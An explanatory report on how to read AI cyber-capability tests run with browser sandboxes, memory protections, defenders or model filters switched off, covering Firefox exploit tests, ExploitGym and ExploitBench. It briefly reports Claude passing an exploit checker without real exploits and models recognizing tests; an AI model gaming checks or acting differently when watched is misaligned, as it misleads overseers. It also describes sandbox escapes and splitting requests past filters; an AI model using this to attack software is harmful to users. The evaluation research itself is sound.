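# Interpreting AI capability tests run with real-world defenses switched off

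## What gets switched off in a capability test, and why it matters

A capability test measures what an AI model can do under conditions the tester sets. AI companies and government institutes run these tests to learn whether a new model could, for instance, break into a company's network or coach a beginner through work with a dangerous virus. Many of the best-known results come from defenses-off tests, which leave out at least one obstacle that would normally be present in the real world.

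In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into attacks. Claude succeeded with two of them, reading and writing a file on the target machine as an intruder would. Both attacks would have failed against ordinary Firefox, which has security features that Anthropic had removed from the test environment. The most important of these was the sandbox, which confines a program so that taking it over does not give control of the rest of the computer.

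Security researchers distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw in software, from an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw to cause harm. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit take different skills. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, gives the example of working out exactly which inputs will corrupt a program's memory so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's code. In a modern browser, even a working exploit is usually only one part of a successful attack. Firefox displays website content in a sandboxed process, separate from a more privileged one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker needs one flaw to take over the sandboxed process and another to escape it. The blogger Alderson counts another layer on phones, where the operating system confines the whole browser. Attacks that combine several flaws to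 get through the browser's sandbox are called "full-chain" exploits, and Anthropic said that Claude was not yet writing them. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, likewise said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that one vulnerability, even a serious one, is not enough to hack Firefox.

### Four kinds of missing defense

The sandbox is a target protection, a technical barrier within the system under attack, which security writers call a mitigation. Another is memory randomization, which puts a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know where to aim. A more familiar example is a phone's lockout after several wrong passcodes. When testers remove such protections, they measure an attack on a weaker version of the product than the one people use.

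Active defenders are people or automated systems that watch a network, investigate alerts and respond while an attack is under way. A familiar example is a bank's fraud desk, which freezes a card after a strange purchase abroad. An attack on a company network takes many steps, and defenders could notice it at any of them. Without defenders, a model can trigger alerts and nobody will respond. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its tests, Ghanem (2025) said that a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks.

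Testers may also switch off model safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, account checks and usage monitoring that limit what a deployed AI model will do for a user. These safeguards are why a chatbot may decline to write a fake email from a bank. Their effect can be very large. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to members of a program for security professionals, responded to 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. These figures count responses, not successful attacks. Members could also get Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but that version responded to only 2%, presumably because the model's own training to refuse remained in place. "Safeguards off" can therefore mean different things depending on which layer the tester removed.

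The last category is the attacker's ordinary obstacles, meaning everything an attacker has to manage besides the technical work: getting in, obtaining credentials or materials, finding the time, and living with the fear of arrest. Tests on simulated networks often skip the first of these by giving the model a foothold, which is access to some part of the network from the start. Security specialists call this assumed compromise. Ghanem explained that AISI's networks started this way because attackers have many ways to gain such access, and the institute wanted to know what a model could do after that.

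In biology the missing obstacle is more likely to be physical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. Unlike a sandbox, which someone has to switch off, these barriers are absent from a test unless someone builds them in, so they are also easy to leave out of the write-up.

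One test can drop several defenses and keep others, so a headline that mentions only a model's disabled safeguards can be incomplete. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it was testing, so the results do not reflect performance in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), there was also no security team watching the simulated network, and a setup mistake left the models in roughly the position of an attacker with a foothold. The network's own protections were still in place, and AISI had followed many standard defensive practices in building it.

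### Capability and risk

Capability means what a model can do under stated conditions, while risk means how likely harm is in the world and how bad it would be. A capability claim is incomplete without its conditions. For example, in early 2026 it was true that Claude could exploit Firefox when the sandbox was absent, but leaving out the missing sandbox made the claim misleading.

A good deal has to happen between a capability and a harm. Someone has to want to do damage, get hold of a capable model, get past its safeguards, reach a target, beat the target's protections and defenders, and then do something harmful with the access. A test usually covers a few of these steps. Take some invented numbers. A model breaks into an undefended test network in 8 runs out of 10, and real defenses would stop nine in ten of those successes. Each real attempt then works 8 times in 100:

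0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If criminals make ten such attempts in a year, the expected number of break-ins is 0.8, rising to 800 if they make ten thousand. The test supplied only the 8 in 10 figure. The share of attempts that defenses would stop, the number of attempts, and the harm done by a typical break-in have to come from other sources. That harm could range from an afternoon's lost work at a company to the shutdown of a hospital.

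The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for part of this problem, namely that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report lists capability tests as one practice among several, alongside threat modeling (working out in advance where harm could come from) and incident reporting.

Events in the fall of 2026 showed how loosely the two can be connected. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a news story of September 22, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September.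 The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. None of the weaknesses they used was new. On that account, the risk rose because ordinary attacks became cheaper and easier to repeat, which a test of the strongest model at its best would probably not have detected.

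The same agency does treat capability as a factor in risk. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of the leading models changes the "risk calculus" for all organizations.

### Cyber ranges, uplift studies and system cards

Much of the evidence on hacking comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing or testing attacks and defense. AISI describes its own as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into chains, so an attacker must get through one stage to reach the next. Ranges grew out of a simpler exercise, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. These challenges are easy to grade because the player either returns the string or doesn't. Ghanem complained that they tend to involve a handful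 of Linux machines that can all see one another, with hardly any false leads. A range can mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network, and measure whether the attacker got data out.

Realistic ranges are hard to come by, though. Ghanem said this was partly because the people who can build them are busy defending the real systems the ranges would imitate, and partly because the biggest market is for training people, where ranges are often built to teach one particular weakness. Companies have since moved into testing AI as well. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) describes a security training firm's range where AI agents and human operators work side by side. Some outside evaluators also test models on real software and hardware. In tests of this kind reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI model solved 39% of the challenges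 rated hard and none of those in the top tier, "elite".

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Academic groups, AI companies and government institutes run these studies, which matter most in biology, where a person has to do the physical work. An uplift study shows what particular people do with a model's help, whereas a range can show what the model does by itself. The study's result therefore depends heavily on who those people are and what the researchers ask them to do.

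Researchers do not fully agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that in AI safety research it means an increase in human capability, with attention to whether the increase creates or worsens a danger, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain from AI access. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Not all uplift studies aim for a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a research team tried out its protocol on volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for this kind of work, and recommended a detailed description of how AI changes what people do at the lab bench.

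A system card is an AI laboratory's own report on a new model, covering the tests it ran, how the model did, and the safeguards it has applied. Some cards also include results from outside testers. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Thesis9 summarizes, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk framework. A card is often the only public account of how a company set up a test, so outsiders depend on it to learn which defenses were missing, but companies have commercial reasons to withhold some of that information.

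### Elicitation

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training and computing budget to get the best possible performance from a model. Ghanem described one manual approach, which was to pick a hard hacking task and work with the model to see what it would take to get a solution, with a person giving hints along the way. Testers can also let the model use more computation. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt on its ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expected that it would have got further with a larger budget.

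Testers particularly worry about underestimating a model, because a success shows that it can do the task under those conditions, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor or the budget too small. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest range, but Thesis9 reports that AISI acknowledged it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI said that even the newer models' successes should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling" of their abilities.

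A refusal causes the same trouble, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Some models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this recognition has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result. Attackers, meanwhile, can keep trying new prompts and tools for months after a model is released. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot recall it.

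### Two opposite errors

A model's success in a test with defenses switched off is not by itself a forecast of real attacks. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led to some alarming predictions. Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* mentions a newspaper columnist who worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. A demonstration against a browser engine without its sandbox, however impressive, cannot support a prediction like that by itself.

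Treating a result as meaningless because a defense was switched off is also a mistake. Marcus objected that, with sandboxing turned off, the model had a much easier job than it would in real life. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, passed on a similar complaint that the attack on Firefox required common security features to be disabled. Both are right about the setup, but Marcus still took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defenses needed attention. Anthropic had already noted, when discussing the cruder attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, that people do find vulnerabilities that escape the sandbox, and that an attack like Claude's is one of the parts a complete exploit needs.

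## Claude's Firefox exploits, tested without the browser sandbox

Most web pages contain programs written in JavaScript, which the browser's script engine starts running when the page loads, whether or not the site is trustworthy. To keep pages fast, the engine translates JavaScript into machine code while running it, and a mistake in that translation can let a malicious page read or overwrite memory it should not be able to access. An attacker with enough control over memory can make the browser run instructions of their choosing, which security specialists call code execution.

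Browser makers expect attackers to exploit the engine occasionally, so Firefox runs it inside a sandboxed content process. That process cannot freely open files on the computer and must go through the more privileged parent process to reach anything outside the sandbox. Mozilla says each content process is specific to one site, so an attacker who exploits only the engine takes over a process that was already displaying the attacker's own page. The attacker might escape through a flaw in how the parent process handles messages from the content process.

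### Two exploits from several hundred attempts

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes work that began as a search for flaws in Firefox, which the team chose because it is complex and unusually well tested. Claude Opus 4.6 could rediscover many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but it might have read about those in its training data, so the team asked it to find new ones. It reported a memory flaw in the script engine after twenty minutes. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. These flaws were in the current version of Firefox, so the missing sandbox does not weaken these findings.

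The team then gave Claude the vulnerabilities and asked it to exploit them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), a companion post by Ben Asher and colleagues, describes the setup. Claude worked on a stripped-down, standalone copy of the script engine that resembled a content process without its sandbox. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file and write a copy of it somewhere else. An automatic checker tested whether the exploit had worked, and the team had to tighten it several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

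Claude had about 350 attempts, with varying hints about where to look, at a total cost of roughly $4,000. It succeeded twice, at about $2,000 per exploit. Five other Claude models, including the previous Opus, never succeeded.

The sandbox prevents a content process from reading arbitrary files. In ordinary Firefox, the same exploit could have taken over the content process but would then have failed to open the file. The test therefore measured whether Claude could take control of the engine, and reading the file was a convenient way to prove it.

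Ben Asher and colleagues called the exploits "crude" for this reason, but they were still worried about the trend and the possibility of adding a sandbox escape. Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage, but the researchers thought it unlikely that this gap would last very long. The result could also overstate Claude's ability. The companion post suggests that the flaw they studied may have been easy to exploit, since Claude did not have to combine several attacks.

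### The same test with Claude Mythos Preview

The gap lasted about a month. In April 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which included a standardized version of the Firefox test. The model received 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and had five trials on each, 250 in all. Anthropic told it to start from a particular category, but it could look through the others and choose which flaw to exploit. A controlled crash earned half marks and code execution full marks. As before, the test had no process sandbox, and it also left out Firefox's other layered protections.

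Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of trials, against 0.8% for Opus 4.6. In whole numbers that is 181 trials against two.

The percentage makes it sound as though Mythos Preview could exploit nearly three-quarters of the flaws. In fact almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without crashes from those two. The system card's charts show the following results, where "any success" includes the half marks:

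| Model | Full code execution, all bugs | Any success, all bugs | Full code execution, two bugs removed | Any success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to about a sixteenth when the two bugs it exploited most were removed. Both versions of the test lacked the sandbox, so the drop came from removing those bugs. The model still gained partial control in most trials, but it usually needed an especially useful bug to turn that into a working exploit. Across all the trials it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The number of distinct bugs is a better measure of how much of Firefox's engine the model could break than its 72.4% success rate.

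The higher figure is still meaningful, because a real attacker would also pick the easiest flaw on the list, and recognizing it was part of the task. Opus 4.6 had access to the same two bugs and hardly ever succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 did better when they were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognized the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them, and explored the alternatives properly only once those two were unavailable.

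So the 72.4% describes how reliably the model could exploit a good flaw when given one. The number of good flaws depends on the software, and Mozilla had already fixed these two. But the improvement in skill extended beyond them. Epoch AI later combined results from several hacking benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

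Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports higher scores for later models, with full exploits in 52.4% of trials for Claude Opus 5, 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. These trials still used the crashes from Firefox 147 and had no sandbox. The 98.0% score leaves little room to measure further progress on this task, and it is no more informative about escaping a sandbox than the 0.8% was.

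### How the missing sandbox dropped out of the story

Anthropic explained the missing sandbox in the main text of both its March posts, but the explanation was easier to overlook in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported the 181 successes near the top of a very long post and called them "JavaScript shell exploits", a phrase that would alert specialists but few other readers. They mentioned the missing sandbox in a footnote. Further down the post, they described all its exploits in a parenthesis as "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". This was not true of the Firefox benchmark, so they presumably meant the attacks on previously unknown flaws covered in that part of the post.

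Some of the coverage misreported the results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* described the 72.4% as a share of the vulnerabilities that Mythos identified, but it was a share of trials, on flaws that an older model had identified. The same sentence mentioned Firefox's JavaScript shell but not the sandbox. The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing* called the 181 successes "exploit chains", which implies that the model had combined flaws to get through several layers of defense.

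FeedBagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits* was the worst version. It presented a test with no sandbox as a test of breaking sandboxes, and suggested that the security of the modern internet might be failing as a result.

Marcus and Newport, the skeptics mentioned earlier, did report that the protections were off. But a reader who knew only that could wrongly conclude that Mythos Preview could not escape a browser's sandbox. The post by Carlini and colleagues also described browser attacks, separate from the benchmark, in which the model had escaped one.

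### Finding a way out of the sandbox

Mozilla's experience is good evidence that even in early 2026 models could find flaws in the sandbox as well as exploit the engine, so the sandbox's absence from the tests doesn't by itself show that the exploits were close to harmless. After fixing the first flaws that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own system for running models on Firefox's code, in which a model could write and run test cases to check its suspicions. In early experiments, Mozilla asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced two crude exploits in 350 attempts, to look for sandbox escapes. Mozilla was impressed by how many unknown vulnerabilities it found in the code that spans Firefox's processes.

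Mozilla then switched to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 bugs the model had found, compared with the 22 from Anthropic's first search. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It normally keeps the details of such bugs private for several months, but it published a dozen reports early because of the public interest. Several of those reports described sandbox escapes.

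These findings also depend on a condition, nearly the opposite of Anthropic's, which was to test the initial break-in without requiring a sandbox escape. When Mozilla's system looked for a sandbox escape, it assumed that the attacker had already taken over the content process through another flaw. The model could even rewrite parts of Firefox, provided the altered code ran only inside the sandbox. The models could evidently manage both halves of an attack, but neither exercise required a model to combine them into an attack that worked on an unmodified browser.

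It is also unknown how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could have used to escape the sandbox. Mozilla bases its high-severity rating on the symptoms of a crash and generally does not build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug. The headline of Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) is fair as a count of flaws, because a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers did not know about.

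There is also evidence that the sandbox holds. Security researchers had previously escaped it by tampering with certain shared objects in the parent process, so Mozilla redesigned Firefox to prevent changes to those objects by default. When Mozilla's engineers read the models' logs, they found many attempts to escape the same way, all of which had failed. Anthropic also reported in the Mythos Preview system card that an early version of the model, in outside testing, found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. That sandbox was the kind used to confine an AI agent, so the result does not transfer directly to browsers, but it shows that a well-maintained barrier can stop a very capable model.

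Many desktop programs are built on a browser engine, but their makers do not always maintain it well or keep the browser's protections. In Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, a security researcher targeted the chat program Discord because its main window had no sandbox and its copy of Chrome was nine major versions out of date. Two bugs were enough for a full attack on the program, although an attacker would still have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver it. The researcher had to supervise Claude Opus for a week and lost patience before trying other programs. Still, Discord's main window normally ran on people's computers without a sandbox, the test condition that critics of Anthropic's result found unrealistic.

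### Complete attacks on protected browsers

A working full-chain exploit answers the sandbox objection more directly, and Carlini and colleagues reported some on the same day as the 72.4% figure. Mythos Preview had found flaws in several browsers and, without human help, combined them into attacks on the script engine. The researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. In one case they added a sandbox escape and a further flaw in the operating system, so that visiting a page would let an attacker write to the core of the victim's computer. Because the flaws were still unpatched, Anthropic named no browser and published no details, so outsiders could not check the claim at the time.

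Firmer evidence came by the fall. In August, the security company XBOW built a full exploit chain against Chrome in six days. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules Google had introduced in April. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) shows a web page opening the computer's calculator, a traditional, harmless way to prove that an attacker could run any program. The chain used three bugs and worked on a real beta release of Chrome. XBOW estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build it.

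According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the AI was publicly available, and Google has since fixed all three bugs. The $250,000 reward is useful outside confirmation that the attack was real, but it does not show that a model could do the whole job alone, because XBOW's researchers divided the work into narrower tasks and ran them in parallel.

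Anthropic described a more autonomous case on October 28. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an internal research model combined four flaws to run code outside the sandbox of an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac, within seconds of a page loading. The attack needed so many steps partly because Chrome's engine has its own memory sandbox inside the process sandbox. Anthropic said the work took "little human involvement" but did not specify what people did at each stage. Google's release notes do credit an Anthropic researcher, assisted by Claude, for specific fixes.

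The closest counterpart to the original Firefox test came two days later and used a different model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to imitate an attacker of limited skill. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and the researchers let GLM study those fixes for clues to flaws still present in the current release.

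GLM, a freely available model, produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, with the browser's normal protections on, including the sandbox. A visitor only had to load a page for the attack to read a file from their computer and send it to the attacker. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could read a file only because the sandbox had been removed. GLM succeeded less than eight months after Anthropic published that result.

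Computing cost about $1,000 per version, although the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on building the test environment and on preliminary experiments. The flaws available to GLM again made a large difference. The published fixes helped it find a way into Firefox, but the browser's protections still blocked it from the file. Its attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same separate, unpublished flaw to get past those protections, so the six successes were not independent defeats of Firefox's defenses. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. They spent a similar sum on Chrome, but GLM never got through.

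These attacks don't show how many of Mythos Preview's 181 exploits would have worked in a complete Firefox, and Anthropic's system cards do not include a version of the test with the sandbox on. The number could well be zero, because an exploit that takes over only the script engine would fail against the sandbox. But a model facing the sandbox might look for an escape instead, as GLM did, and the only way to find out how often that works is to rerun the test with the protections on.

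## ExploitGym: the same vulnerabilities with protections off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many more vulnerabilities than Anthropic's Firefox test did, first with protections off and then with them on. The benchmark, released in May, contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 are in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what other programs may do.

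University researchers designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. Anthropic said that when it released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure the model.

### What the models had to do

In each task, the model received a program's source code, a description of one vulnerability and an input that triggered it. The model had one attempt, lasting up to two hours, to turn the vulnerability into an exploit that ran code with unauthorized privileges. The researchers withheld the developers' fix because it would have revealed the vulnerability's cause.

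To check for success, ExploitGym hid a freshly generated string where only such an exploit could reach it. A second AI agent then read the record of the attempt to confirm that the model had used the assigned vulnerability. This rule excluded many real break-ins. Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks but got credit for 157, while GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 and got credit for 120. In the uncredited cases, the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. An attacker could use either flaw, so the official scores understate how often the models broke in. But keeping the flaw constant makes it easier to compare models and to measure a protection's effect.

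Two of the researchers checked the AI judges' decisions on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them every time. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed 56 times and wrongly accepted an unrelated flaw in the other two. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were graded only by the Claude judge, so their scores may be slightly too high.

### The protections

For ordinary programs, the researchers could switch off stack canaries and memory randomization, which keeps memory addresses unpredictable. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the address that tells a program where to continue after a function ends. An attack that overwrites the address will usually change the canary too, which lets the program detect the attack.

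V8 also had memory randomization and a protection called the heap sandbox. The heap sandbox replaces direct memory addresses in the engine's data with entries in a table, so an attacker who corrupts the data cannot simply point it at any part of the program's memory. It limits what an attacker can do inside the engine's process, unlike the process sandbox that was missing from the Firefox tests.

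The two kernel protections were kernel address randomization, which loads the kernel at a different address each time the computer starts, and a restriction on user namespaces. A user namespace is a private environment in which an ordinary program can gain extra privileges, so the restriction keeps attackers from reaching kernel code they could otherwise exploit.

Even with protections off, the model started every kernel task inside a separate sandbox and had to break out of it.

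### How many successes survived

The researchers first ran every task with these protections off. They then turned the protections on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The table shows the number of successes with protections off and on. The last column is the survival share, the fraction of the original successes that the model repeated.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Survival share |
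|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

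For Mythos Preview, the calculation is:

45 ÷ 157 = 0.287

The protections stopped most of every model's exploits, but the share that survived varied too much between models for a single discount to convert "off" scores into "on" scores. Applying Mythos Preview's survival share to GPT-5.4's 54 successes would predict 15 or 16 survivors, but only three survived. GPT-5.4's share would predict about nine survivors for Mythos Preview, which had 45.

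The drop in successes also depends on the target and its protections. With protections on, Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes in V8 but only 23% in ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 kept 11% in V8 and 36% in the kernel, so one model can lose the most on a type of target where another loses relatively little.

Overall, the stronger models in this sample lost a smaller share of their successes when protections were turned on, which widened the relative gap between models. Mythos Preview had about 30% more successes than GPT-5.5 with protections off and more than twice as many with them on. In V8, it led 38 to 27 without protections and 17 to 3 with them. Two models that score similarly with defenses off may therefore perform very differently against protected software. In the kernel, however, GPT-5.5 led in both conditions and kept a larger share of its successes.

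Some of the exploits that still worked with the protections on relied on gaps in those protections. Memory randomization, for instance, moves data in large blocks, so the last few digits of an address stay predictable. Some exploits changed only those digits, or guessed the few digits they were missing. To escape V8's heap sandbox, the models used techniques that human researchers had already described.

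Wang and colleagues also describe an exploit that failed when the protections were restored. GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only a harmless error in the normal version. It worked out why the crash happened, found a variation that read memory it should not have been able to read, and built that into full code execution. Memory randomization then left the exploit without reliable addresses, and sandboxing blocked its final steps. GPT-5.4 had still correctly identified a dangerous flaw behind a harmless-looking error, which would be useful to an attacker who knew how to get past the protections.

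### What the survival shares leave out

The researchers turned the protections on only for tasks that a model had already solved without them. A model that failed a task without the protections would probably also fail with them, but each model had only one attempt per task, so some failures may have been bad luck. Mythos Preview's 45 successes therefore cover only tasks it solved both times, and its score might have been slightly higher if it had been tested on every task with the protections on.

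Luck also affects the successes. A model that solves a task once may fail on a second try under the same conditions, and the paper reports no control run to show how often this happens. Suppose Mythos Preview would have repeated only two-thirds of its 157 successes with the protections still off. That would be about 105 tasks, and the 45 it still solved with the protections on would be 43% of that number. Weaker models may solve a larger share of their tasks by luck, so the protections may not explain all of the difference between models in the share of successes they kept.

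Several of the numbers are also very small. Opus 4.6 kept none of its 15 successes, but a model that could really repeat one in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of that result:

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

GPT-5.4's perfect record in the kernel rests on a single task.

The time limit probably matters more when the protections are on, because getting past them takes extra work. Wang and colleagues gave two of the models six hours per task with the protections off. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Some of the exploits that Mythos Preview lost when the protections were on might therefore have worked with more time. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often gave up too soon, after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit.

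The published comparison turns all of a target's protections back on together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. It also does not cover Windows, iPhones or Android.

The most important limit of these results for browser security is that, even with protections on, the models attacked V8 as a standalone program rather than a complete copy of Chrome. Mythos Preview's 17 surviving V8 exploits therefore got past only the engine's own defenses. According to the paper, the browser's process sandbox also helped to stop GPT-5.4's exploit, but that sandbox is not among the V8 protections that the benchmark lists as switchable.

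### The run with OpenAI's filters on

The main experiments used models without their usual filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off for approved security researchers. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had made any tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. In the remaining attempts, the model made an average of 4.4 successful requests and was still examining the target when the filters blocked it.

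No attempt got past the filters, so the 88.2% is not the share of attempts they stopped. On this test the filters were more effective than the target protections, under which GPT-5.5 still repeated 21 of its successes.

Memory randomization protects a program from anyone who attacks it, including someone using a different AI model or none, whereas OpenAI's filters can protect any program but only from people who use OpenAI's service. This run also used the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which did not try to disguise the task, so it shows only that the filters stop someone who asks openly for an exploit. A determined attacker might try to hide the purpose of the request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

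Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23 because of their training. The benchmark counts these refusals as failures, so the scores may slightly understate what the two models could do.

### ExploitBench: protections on from the start

In the same week, Lee and Brumley (2026) published *EXPLOITBENCH*, which tests models with V8's protections on throughout. They argue that switching off protections such as the heap sandbox changes "the capability being measured". Without the heap sandbox, an attacker who corrupts the engine's data may be able to reach the rest of the program's memory directly. With it, the same corruption gives control only over a fenced-off area, and getting out requires other techniques. A model could therefore be good at corrupting the engine's data but unable to escape the sandbox.

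To find out where models get stuck, Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 steps. Two show that the model has reached the faulty code, and three show that it has triggered the flaw. Four cover different kinds of control over memory inside the heap sandbox, and five cover access to memory outside it, including finding the addresses that randomization is supposed to hide. The last two are redirecting the program and running the attacker's own code.

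The grading software checks each step using secret values and memory layouts that change each round. This defeated 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses and would have worked only by chance or on one particular run.

The benchmark covers 41 V8 vulnerabilities. The model receives the developers' fix but no input that triggers the flaw, the reverse of what it receives in ExploitGym. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per vulnerability and limited each attempt to 300 turns rather than a fixed time, because some companies' systems respond more slowly than others. The table shows on how many vulnerabilities each model reached a given stage in at least one attempt when run without its maker's own software tools.

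| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the heap sandbox | Some access outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

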